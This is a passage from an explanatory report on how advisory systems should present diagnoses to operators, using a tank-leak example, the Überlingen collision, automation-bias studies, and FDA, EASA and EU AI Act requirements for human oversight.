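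Suppose the pressure in line B is low in 90% of leaks and in 5% of false reports. Among the 493 reports, low pressure would appear in about 85 real leaks and 20 false reports, which raises the chance of a leak to 81%. If the pressure is normal, the chance drops to about 2%. This works only if the check is independent of the detector. If the detector has already used the pressure, or if the detector and the check depend on the same faulty meter, checking the pressure adds little or nothing.

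A screen for the operator should therefore show how often reports like this one are true and what to check next:

> Line B may be leaking. About 1 in 5 reports like this are real. Checking line B's pressure can help confirm or rule out a leak. If the pressure is low, about 4 in 5 of these reports are real. If it is normal, about 1 in 50 are.

The detection rate belongs in the technical documentation. It measures how often the detector reports a leak when there is one, but an operator who has received a report wants to know whether the leak is real.

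The operator should also be able to view the assumptions behind the figure, including how many past cases it uses and the conditions in which they occurred. If technicians have just replaced a joint in line B, leaks may be the cause in 1 of 20 cases, and the same report would be true about 71% of the time. If the adviser doesn't account for the repair, its figure will be far too low, and an operator who knows about the repair should be able to see why.

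Designers can also reduce the number of false reports. If the false-alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.1% with no loss of detection, about 83% of reports would be true. This may help operators more than any improvement in wording, because people who see four false reports for every true one will probably start to discount every report.

### Confidence that changes with the evidence

Operators cannot tell from an average success rate whether the adviser is reliable at a given moment. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied pilots in a simulator who dealt with ice on the aircraft with help from a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw its confidence updated continually during the flight. The second group had fewer stalls caused by icing and were more likely to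 reverse their first response when it proved wrong.

That last result is probably the most important for an advisory display. A pilot who has already acted on advice has little reason to reconsider it, and a drop in the aid's displayed confidence provides one. This helps only if that confidence falls when the aid is more likely to be wrong. A system that kept showing 90% confidence throughout a mistake would encourage the operator to keep following its advice.

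For the tank, the adviser might put the probability of a leak at 60% at 14:32 and raise it to 80% at 14:36, when the pressure in line B falls further. At 14:41 a technician's portable meter shows that the make-up flow is only 4.0 kilograms per second, and the adviser lowers the probability to 5%. The screen should show this history with a reason beside each change. An operator who decided at 14:36 to isolate the line would need to see why the probability fell, because the change removes the reason for that decision. The display should not respond to small fluctuations, or operators will spend their time watching the number.

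People differ in how they interpret words such as "likely", although these words seem friendlier than percentages. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked members of the public in 24 countries to interpret the terms that the UN's climate panel uses for probability. People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended ones when a numerical range appeared beside each term.

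Unlike a climate panel, a plant can train its readers in a small set of terms. Even so, writing "likely (60–80%)" takes little space and gives operators less to remember. A range is also better than a single figure such as 73%, which implies too much precision when the adviser has only a few dozen past cases to go on.

Another option is to colour-code a language model's output to show its confidence. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments under way on this approach for nuclear plant work. The researchers are measuring operators' behaviour, trust and eye movements, and are also extending their research to compare students with employees of Idaho National Laboratory. The model's stated confidence may be unreliable, in which case displaying it clearly could do harm.

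### When the case is outside the system's competence

A system can report high confidence in a diagnosis that fits the readings poorly. Many classifiers score each possible cause and then divide each score by the total, so that the results add up to 100%. Suppose a leak, a drifted meter and a stuck gauge score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for how well they fit the readings. The display shows 60%, 30% and 10%. If the scores were 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001, the display would show the same percentages, even though all three causes would fit the readings very poorly.

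The adviser therefore needs a separate measure of fit, based on the scores before the division or on how closely the readings resemble cases in its data. When the fit is poor, the screen should replace the percentages with a plain statement, such as "None of the known faults explains these readings well". A small warning beside a large "60% leak" would leave the operator to decide which to believe.

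*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists this problem among "systemic" automation failures. In one type, the automation works as intended but operates outside the conditions it was designed for, with no information about its own limits. In another, faulty sensors cause erratic behaviour in otherwise sound software, as happened with the 737 MAX. Neither type would necessarily trigger an ordinary fault message, because the software itself has not broken. The Halden project is using a small-reactor simulator to study how such failures affect operators and which interventions might help.

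The adviser can easily detect some limits, such as an input that has failed validation or a plant mode that its rules do not cover, and give no diagnosis. Unfamiliar readings are harder because the software needs a threshold for how unusual is too unusual. Withholding advice can also mean losing correct advice, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 cases, 950 are familiar and 50 are not. The adviser gets 96% of the familiar cases and only 40% of the unfamiliar ones right, making 68 errors in all. A filter then withholds advice in 40 of the unfamiliar cases but also, by mistake, in 60 familiar ones.

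The errors fall to about 42, but the operator now gets no advice in 100 cases, including about 58 familiar ones where the advice would have been correct. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well operators manage alone and how much harm the errors would do. A designer can adjust the filter, but no setting will remove every wrong answer and keep every correct one.

The filter would also miss the open sampling valve, because the readings look like those of an ordinary leak. For a known gap like this, the screen can show a permanent note beside the diagnosis: "This system has no data on the sampling valve."

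Operators must also be able to see when advice that was valid is no longer supported. Suppose the adviser recommends isolating line B, and then the pressure gauge its diagnosis depends on fails. If the recommendation stays on the screen, the operator may act on it without knowing that the gauge has failed. If it disappears, the operator may conclude that the leak has stopped. The adviser should mark the recommendation as withdrawn, show when and why, and keep the remaining readings in view. It could also name the procedure to follow without a diagnosis.

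## What keeps the decision with the operator?

An operator who finds a mistake in the advice must also be able to refuse it. The operator has formal authority if the rules allow a refusal, and effective authority if they have the time, information, skill and organisational backing to refuse in practice. In the tank case, a "Reject" button gives the operator formal authority. Effective authority also requires enough of the 33 minutes to look at line B, a pressure reading that does not depend on the adviser, recent practice in finding leaks, and a supervisor who will tolerate an honest mistake.

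An operator can have formal authority over a decision without having effective authority. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, gives the example of Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq war, who fired on a British and a US aircraft, killing three people, because the system had classified the aircraft as threats. The crews were supposed to oversee the system, but checking a classification independently took a lot of mental effort, and their training had not stressed it enough. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some systems, and Bye asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight".

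### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, the traffic collision avoidance system, and investigators found no sign that either unit had malfunctioned. The table follows the timeline in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

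| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS advises a climb as the crew begins to descend | TCAS advises a descent, and the pilot complies |
| 33 | The copilot points out the advice to climb. The pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
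| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb, and the copilot speaks up again | |

The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. BFU concluded that without TCAS, the controller's instruction would have been enough, although it was late, because only the Tupolev would have descended. TCAS gives two converging aircraft complementary advice, so they would have moved apart if both crews had obeyed it. Instead, one crew followed the controller, the other followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended.

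The Tupolev's pilot in command had full formal authority but did not know what TCAS was advising in the other cockpit. According to BFU, one possible reason for his choice is that he did not know TCAS normally issues complementary advice. The copilot probably understood the system better, but he had no official function on that flight, and his two remarks were not forceful enough to change the decision.

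The controller could not have known about the advice either, because TCAS did not send it to the ground. He was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years. He covered two workstations and two radio frequencies. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual warning of conflicts between aircraft. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone him, but could not get through.

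### The rule that followed

The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to TCAS advice, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions and left the final decision to the pilot in command. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, also left pilots their "best judgement and full authority". BFU accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final say, but pointed out that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

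FlightGlobal reported that Russian procedures put the controller first, while the European Joint Aviation Authorities put TCAS first. But knowing the rule might not have been enough to make pilots follow TCAS. Pilots from British, Danish and other airlines told *Flight International*'s Learmount that they would probably have obeyed the controller too, although they knew their procedures required the opposite. The Tupolev's pilots had taken a TCAS course but had never practised in a simulator, because the available simulators weren't equipped with TCAS.

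Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that pilots obey TCAS regardless of what a controller tells them. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004), crews must now comply immediately with a TCAS instruction to climb or descend, even if a controller contradicts it. Only stall, wind shear and ground-proximity warnings take precedence. The US FAA's notice *Responding to a TCAS resolution advisory (RA)* adds that pilots should comply despite contradictory visual cues.

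A near-collision over Japan in January 2001 shows why seeing the other aircraft is a poor reason for a pilot to reject a TCAS advisory. Two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board were converging when a controller confused them and told the wrong one to descend. Its captain could see the other jet. When he received a TCAS advisory to climb, he kept descending, partly because he had already reduced power and feared a stall. He had considered the decision, but the other crew had just received a TCAS advisory to descend too. Investigators later estimated that he had enough speed to gain some height.

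The pilot still flies the manoeuvre, but TCAS is barely advisory any more because the 2003 rule gives pilots so little discretion to refuse its advice. This is reasonable because the pilot has seconds to decide and has less information than the system about what the other aircraft will do. The advice also works only if both crews follow it.

None of this applies to the tank, where the operator has half an hour and may know about the sampling valve, and no second plant depends on the response. The plant still needs a written order of precedence, which might put the emergency procedures above the adviser and have the shift supervisor settle other conflicts. The supervisor should also see what the adviser has recommended, to avoid unknowingly contradicting it as the Zurich controller did with TCAS. BFU similarly recommended that TCAS advice be sent to controllers automatically.

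### How often people follow wrong advice

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias in simulated cockpits. Pilots followed incorrect automated recommendations even when they contradicted the pilots' own earlier assessments and other evidence. According to Stein, some pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert did so in the simulator. Designers therefore shouldn't rely on operators' own accounts of when they would refuse advice.

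One measure used in medicine is the rate of "negative consultations", which is how often people have the right answer but change their minds after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes this as a more precise measure because it separates automation bias from other errors. Stein puts the rate at 6% to 11% across controlled studies of clinical decision support.

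*Augmentation or erosion?* reports a much larger effect from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
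|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. These figures do not predict error rates in practice, because the suggestions did not come from a real product and a clinic would probably abandon a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. However, *Black Box Warning* cites a study from outside the laboratory in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer's incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

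Wrong advice can also harm decisions more than correct advice improves them. In a large randomised experiment that Stein describes, an accurate AI model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. On those figures, the average gain would disappear if the biased model handled about 20% to 28% of cases. With explanations added, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. Physicians have made similar errors with language models, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*.

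Automation bias does not appear in every study. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that did not find it all tested experts on tasks from their own work. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check the AI's advice.

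*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Participants made an identification, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and both groups discounted correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A design measure that only makes operators more suspicious of the AI could therefore worsen the more common error, discounting correct advice. The study did not test whether people miss problems that the AI fails to mention.

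### Making refusal no harder than acceptance

If the tank's adviser opens a box with "Accept" already highlighted, an operator can agree by pressing one key, perhaps while trying to dismiss something else. To refuse, the operator may have to open a menu and type an explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and corrected fewer of its mistakes when corrections took extra effort. Neither answer should therefore be preselected, and both should take about the same number of steps. This adds an extra action each time the advice is right, which is a minor burden when closing a valve but irritating when the decision is trivial and easily reversed.

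Operators should also control the pace. A recommendation should not take effect just because no one objects within 60 seconds, since a busy operator is the least able to object. The only countdown on the tank screen should show the time left until the make-up valve reaches its limit. Without a deadline for objecting, advice can go unread, so the display needs a reminder that becomes more prominent as the limit approaches.

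Research is unclear on whether time pressure makes automation bias more likely. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists lack of time among the conditions that do, along with high workload and complex tasks. *Stuck on Suggestions* calls the evidence on time pressure ambiguous and suggests that its effect may depend on the task. A stronger reason to let operators set the pace is that they need time to check instruments such as a pressure gauge.

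An override should be easy to use and should apply only to the advice the operator rejects. If the operator rejects the diagnosis of a leak in line B, the software should stop recommending that valve but keep monitoring the tank. It should raise the matter again if the evidence changes, for instance if the pressure in line B falls further. An operator who can't dismiss a single false diagnosis may tire of it and switch off the whole adviser. Easy overrides will let operators dismiss some good advice, but a plant can limit the damage by showing the next shift which advice the crew has rejected.

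Recording the operator's reasons helps the shift and anyone who later investigates the event. But if a system asks for a reason only when the operator refuses its advice, it makes refusing harder and marks it as suspicious. The plant should ask for reasons for both accepting and refusing, or for neither. A short list with an "other" option would take a few seconds, and the operator could complete it after acting.

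It is uncertain whether writing down a reason makes people more careful. In experiments by Skitka and colleagues, cited by Stein, people who felt personally accountable showed less automation bias, but merely complying with a procedure did not give the same protection. Operators could easily treat a compulsory text box as another procedure and enter "as advised".

### A second checker

A second operator can catch errors the first one misses, but this safeguard is weaker when both rely on the same information. Suppose each operator misses 20% of the adviser's errors. If they work independently, only 4% of the errors will get past both. But if both start from the adviser's "probable leak in line B" and look at the same screen, they may miss the same errors, and the share that gets past both could stay close to 20%.

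In Skitka's experiments, teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. Stein adds that each reviewer may assume someone else has checked. Four of the five crew members in the Tupolev's cockpit had discussed the approaching aircraft, but only the copilot questioned the descent.

To add much, the second operator should see the plant data before the adviser's conclusion, have a specific item to check and be able to halt the action. For the tank, the second operator could read line B's pressure aloud before either operator touches the valve. This takes a trained person's time, so Stein reserves independent checks for conclusions that matter to safety. A small night crew may have no one to spare, and the plant should then not count a second checker as a safeguard. The Zurich control centre in effect did count one when its roster listed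 two controllers but one of them was resting.

### Judging before the advice appears

An adviser can also ask for the operator's own judgement first. Researchers call this a "cognitive forcing function", a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps, in which people had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. People given these steps relied less on wrong advice than those who saw the advice and an explanation straight away, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also lists deciding first among the measures that reduce over-reliance, and applies it to language models that use software tools.

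Operators who decide before seeing advice can still be led away from a correct answer. In the studies of negative consultations, clinicians who had already answered correctly abandoned their answer 6% to 11% of the time. The participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* also answered first, but their more common mistake was discounting good advice. People may well be reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to, although that study did not compare different orders, so the discounting may have another cause. Asking for a judgement first probably suits an adviser that is only a little better than its operators. If the adviser is much better, the harm from operators rejecting good advice could outweigh the benefit of their independent judgement.

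For the tank, the software could report the missing 1.5 kilograms per second at once, show the flows and pressures, and hold back only its diagnosis. The operator would choose from "leak", "faulty instrument", "other" or "don't know", and the software would then show its diagnosis beside that choice. "Don't know" has to be an acceptable answer, or operators will pick something at random to get past the question. The software should never hold back the alarm, because operators can't judge a problem they don't know about.

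The delay is safe only if:

time to judge + time to act < time left before harm

In the tank case, the operator needs five minutes to judge and two to close the valve, which fits easily into the 33 minutes available. At Überlingen, TCAS issued its advice 36 seconds before the collision, and the Boeing needed about 14 of those seconds to reach the recommended rate of descent. Requiring the pilot to give an independent opinion on a screen would have used up the time in which the manoeuvre could work.

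Some cases fall in between, such as a disturbance that leaves the crew four minutes to act. The designer could have the adviser recommend a reversible action first, such as starting a standby pump, and ask for the operator's judgement before anything harder to undo. The software should skip this request automatically when time is short, but not just because the adviser's confidence is high, since high-confidence errors most need an independent check.

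### Habit and loss of skill

The operator's effective authority can also fade over months or years, even if the interface doesn't change. An adviser that gives one diagnosis a week and is right 99% of the time will be wrong about once every two years. A new operator may never have seen it fail and may have learned that checking is a waste of time. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are near the end of a shift.

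Skills also weaken without practice. Bye asks whether people who have only ever monitored and reviewed can step in after a long period without acting. Stein argues that reviewers whose AI does the routine checks may lose the fluency they need to judge its failures. He cites the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected after the airspeed sensors iced up and the crew did not respond with the manual recovery that the situation needed. Stein cautions against attributing the accident to automation bias alone, and a single accident cannot show how quickly skills decline. His warning about reviewers is plausible, but it is an argument rather than a measured result.

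The usual way to keep operators able to diagnose faults themselves is to have them practise without the adviser. A crew might diagnose a simulated leak every few months from the flows, levels and pressures alone. This takes time away from other training, and the plant has to maintain the older displays and paper procedures. Training should also include cases in which the adviser is wrong. According to Stein, experiencing deliberate failures reduces automation bias more than being warned that failures are possible, although it does not eliminate it.

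A plant can look for signs that checking has declined. Stein recommends tracking how often people accept or change the AI's conclusions, how thoroughly they verify them and how many deliberately inserted errors they catch in blind tests. A falling score on inserted errors is stronger evidence of a decline than a rising acceptance rate, which may only mean that the AI has improved.

### Mixing good and bad advice

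Bye goes further and asks whether designers could use the hallucinations of language models to give operators good and bad advice in random order. Operators would then have to stay active, because they could never assume that the advice was right. He calls this a "wild idea" and admits it may be too wild.

Missed errors are uncommon, and planting wrong diagnoses to make operators more alert would add to them. Suppose an adviser gives 1,000 diagnoses, of which 60 are wrong, and operators catch 70% of the errors, so they miss 18. If designers plant another 100 wrong diagnoses and operators then catch 85%, they will miss nine of the real errors and 15 of the planted ones, for a total of 24. To keep the total at 18, they would have to catch about 89% of all errors.

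If the operator accepts a diagnosis that was deliberately planted as false, the software could cancel it before anyone touches a valve. This requires a record of which diagnoses are false. Engineers would have to write the false diagnoses themselves, because a language model's hallucinations are errors that nobody has identified. Even then, an operator might spend ten minutes on a planted fault while a real one developed.

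The tests could also reduce operators' trust. In the example, they would raise the share of wrong diagnoses from 6% to about 15%, giving operators good reason to discount every diagnosis. This is more worrying given the finding that people already reject correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice. Operators might also mistake a strange but genuine warning for another test.

Bye's concern about passive operators is still valid, and a simulator is a much safer place to address it. Crews could work through a mixture of good and bad advice without risk to the plant, and learn afterwards which was which. But simulator sessions will not keep an operator alert at four in the morning on an ordinary shift, which is the part of the problem his idea was meant to solve.

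### Blame without the power to check

If an operator accepts wrong advice, the manufacturer and the plant can point out that a human made the decision. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions whether the human really does decide. Its hypothetical example is a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who examines a patient with chest pain and then consults the department's AI system, as the guideline requires. She is formally free to disagree with the system, but she is inexperienced and short of time, and her employer has told her to use it.

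Stein wants the person who approves an AI's finding to be clearly responsible for its correctness, so that nobody can shift that responsibility to the team, the procedure or the software. This is fair for the safety reviews he has in mind, which can last months and leave time to examine the evidence. In a control room, the same rule could punish someone for not making a check they had no time for.

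BFU's investigation is a better model because it found that the Zurich controller noticed the conflict too late, but also identified the management failures that had left him alone with degraded equipment. To judge the tank operator's decision, an investigator would need to know not just which button the operator pressed, but also what was on the screen, how many minutes were left, who else was on shift and when the operator had last practised finding a leak without the adviser.

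## What do aviation, medicine and EU law require?

In US medicine, whether the government regulates an advisory system at all depends partly on how much time and information its user has. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the change in guidance that it revised twice in January 2026. The four conditions below come from FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), and the software must meet all of them:

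1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from a sensor system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

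Software that fails a condition is still legal, but it counts as a device, so the FDA can demand evidence about it. The conditions therefore classify products as devices or non-devices, whereas the nuclear criteria in NUREG-0700 are standards for the quality of an interface. The FDA's interpretation of the statute, unlike the statute itself, is not binding.

The tank's adviser would fail the first condition. FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but continuous glucose monitor readings as a pattern, and twenty minutes of rising make-up flow looks much more like a pattern. FDA acknowledges a continuum, and its examples don't divide neatly. Software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings is a device, while software that uses a lung patient's average daily steps need not be. In practice, the exemption mostly covers advisers that read records, whereas most advisers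 in control rooms and cockpits read live instruments.

### Reviewing the basis

The fourth condition comes closest to what earlier sections called checking the advice. FDA recommends meeting it by having the software or its labelling name the intended users and patients, list the inputs and their required quality, and describe in plain language the method, the data behind it and the validation studies. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values. The most important information should come first, with the rest available on request. Developers of complex or proprietary software have to provide this background too.

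Two of the FDA's hypothetical products illustrate the test. One suggests treatments for kidney failure by matching a patient's record against a named practice guideline. It can pass because it shows how the patient fits the criteria for each treatment and whether any expected data were missing. The other suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Despite the large training set, it fails because the clinician cannot see which inputs the algorithm used, whether the developers validated it on separate data, or which variables mattered most for this patient.

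The condition requires only that a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, so a product could satisfy it even if hardly any clinicians did so. In experiments on automation bias, experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions, which is a reason to want more than the ability to review. FDA notes only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether their design meets the condition.

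### One answer, and little time

The FDA reads the third condition as covering information and options, such as a ranked list of treatments, but not a specific diagnosis or directive. Strictly, then, software that gives one recommendation is a device. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Small changes to a product can remove this leniency, as these pairs from the guidance show:

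| The FDA does not intend to enforce | The FDA still oversees | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart and circulatory problems | Predicts that risk for the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| Recommends a treatment path for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data | Input |
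| Drafts a summary and diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Produces the findings from the image itself | Input |

Under the FDA's standard, a single diagnosis is the only appropriate option when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If the software shows only one diagnosis, that judgement has been made before the clinician sees anything, yet it is the one the clinician most needs to check. The preference for lists is also a limited safeguard, because a hurried clinician may take the first entry.

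The FDA no longer considers urgency under the third condition but still does under the fourth, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained in an agency webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The change helps developers of urgent software very little, because the leniency on single recommendations applies only if the software also meets the fourth condition. An alarm for sepsis or stroke, for example, is still a device.

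The FDA's main reason is that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It also says that automation bias increases in urgent situations, citing a 2004 conference paper by M.L. Cummings. Later research on the effect of time pressure is less clear, but the FDA's main reason doesn't depend on that effect.

The FDA's guidance sets no cutoff in minutes or hours. It treats a 24-hour forecast as too urgent, but not a forecast of deaths within 90 days of a lung transplant, so the tank operator's 33 minutes would surely be too short. The operator could check the diagnosis and close the valve well within that time, but the FDA considers how urgent the decision is, not whether there is time to check. This test is crude, but a regulator can apply it without knowing how busy a particular clinician will be.

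### Generative tools

The guidance has no separate rules for generative AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, noted that the FDA's commissioner had presented the 6 January revisions as a way to promote AI innovation, although the documents did not specifically mention AI. They also thought it unusual that the agency had made such changes without asking for public comment. The 29 January version mentions "AI/ML techniques" once, as an example of a method that a developer might describe. The FDA still listed the guidance as final in September 2026.

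A generative tool therefore faces the same four conditions as any other software. Drafting a summary from a radiologist's written findings, as in the last row of the table, is an obvious use for a language model. The FDA would no longer be lenient if the tool based its diagnosis on information that nobody could trace to accepted sources, such as guidelines or peer-reviewed studies. A model that answers from its training alone would have trouble showing that its information comes from such sources. Retrieving a guideline and displaying the relevant passage gives it a better chance, provided the passage supports the answer.

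### The end of the US "model card" rule

A second US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), took a different approach through its certification of electronic health record systems. Its certified products support more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. ONC's HTI-1 rule required developers who supplied predictive tools with these products to provide "source attributes", which are facts about a tool such as its purpose, development data and measured performance. ONC wanted clinicians to have a consistent set of information for judging the algorithms they used. It also called these the "AI model card" requirements, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026).

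ONC is ending that requirement with a new rule, HTI-5, which it published on 28 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December, with some provisions following on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the rule removes the source attributes and the related duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The removal covers both predictive tools and those that apply published evidence, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged.

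ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. This is plausible, because a doctor with a patient in the room wants to know why the tool flagged that patient, and a general description of its training data doesn't help much. But low use at the bedside is a weak argument for abolishing the record, because a hospital committee could use the same facts to choose between two products, and an investigator could use them to examine a run of bad predictions.

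HTI-5 also weakens the evidence about usability. Developers of certified systems previously had to test the usability of their finished designs and report the results, but now they only have to attest that they followed a safety-enhanced design process. ONC kept a requirement for collecting feedback on evidence-based tools. National Law Review advises developers of predictive tools to check which duties they still have under customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination law. For example, a developer who wants the FDA's exemption still has good reason to disclose the method, the data and the validation results.

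### Aviation: from assistance to teaming

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by its relationship to the person using it. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels, shown here with invented examples from the tank:

| Level | What the AI does | Tank example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Information automation | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Tidies sensor records for the archive |
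| 1. Augmentation and assistance | Supports a person's analysis or decision | Recommends isolating line B |
| 2. Cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Closes the valve while the operator supervises |
| 3. Advanced automation | Operates with little or no real-time intervention | Finds and isolates leaks alone |

Level 1 suits an advisory system better than the nuclear scale of automation does, because a system can reach Level 1 without controlling anything. EASA's more detailed concept paper splits Level 1 into help with information and help with decisions. This distinction is useful because pilots responded differently to status displays and commands. EASA calls Level 2 human-AI teaming, which includes cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, tasks are divided in advance, while in collaboration the person and the system work towards a shared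 goal and can adjust the plan together.

For human factors, EASA asks for a clear and workable human role, including training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. It warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. EASA slides from November 2025 show that the agency was moving over-reliance from its ethics objectives to its human-factors objectives. This seems right, since a designer can do more about over-reliance by improving the display than by stating values.

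On explainability, users should get the information they need to understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs, at a level that suits the situation. The second issue of the concept paper, from March 2024, adds that applicants should decide when to show an explanation based on how urgent the situation is, let the user ask for more detail, and have the system indicate how reliable its output is. Considering timing improves on a general demand for explanations, because a collision warning may be best explained after the aircraft has landed.

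An EASA principle for AI tools used by approved aviation organisations resembles the FDA's fourth condition. A tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. EASA's test is stricter than the FDA's, and probably better, because it requires somebody to check the outputs, whereas the FDA requires only that a clinician could review the advice. However, an organisation could still count a quick glance as verification.

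None of this is yet a binding rule on AI. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It covers assistance and teaming, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal, with three months for comments. On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which it says adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Symbolic AI includes programs that reason with explicit rules, so the guidance, which began with machine learning, would now cover expert systems too. The September paper still lists both documents as proposals.

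### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 13, such a system must be transparent enough for its "deployer" to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or power company. The provider's instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and how the provider measured it, the circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Where applicable, they must also describe any features that help explain an output.

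Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable them to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
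- intervene or stop it safely.

The EU AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but it only requires that people be kept aware of it. A provider might try to satisfy this with a paragraph in the training manual. Practising with deliberate failures does more than a warning, as the last section described, but the Act doesn't specify either. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

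Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement comes closer to giving those people effective authority than an override button does, but the Act sets no minimum time for them to make a decision.

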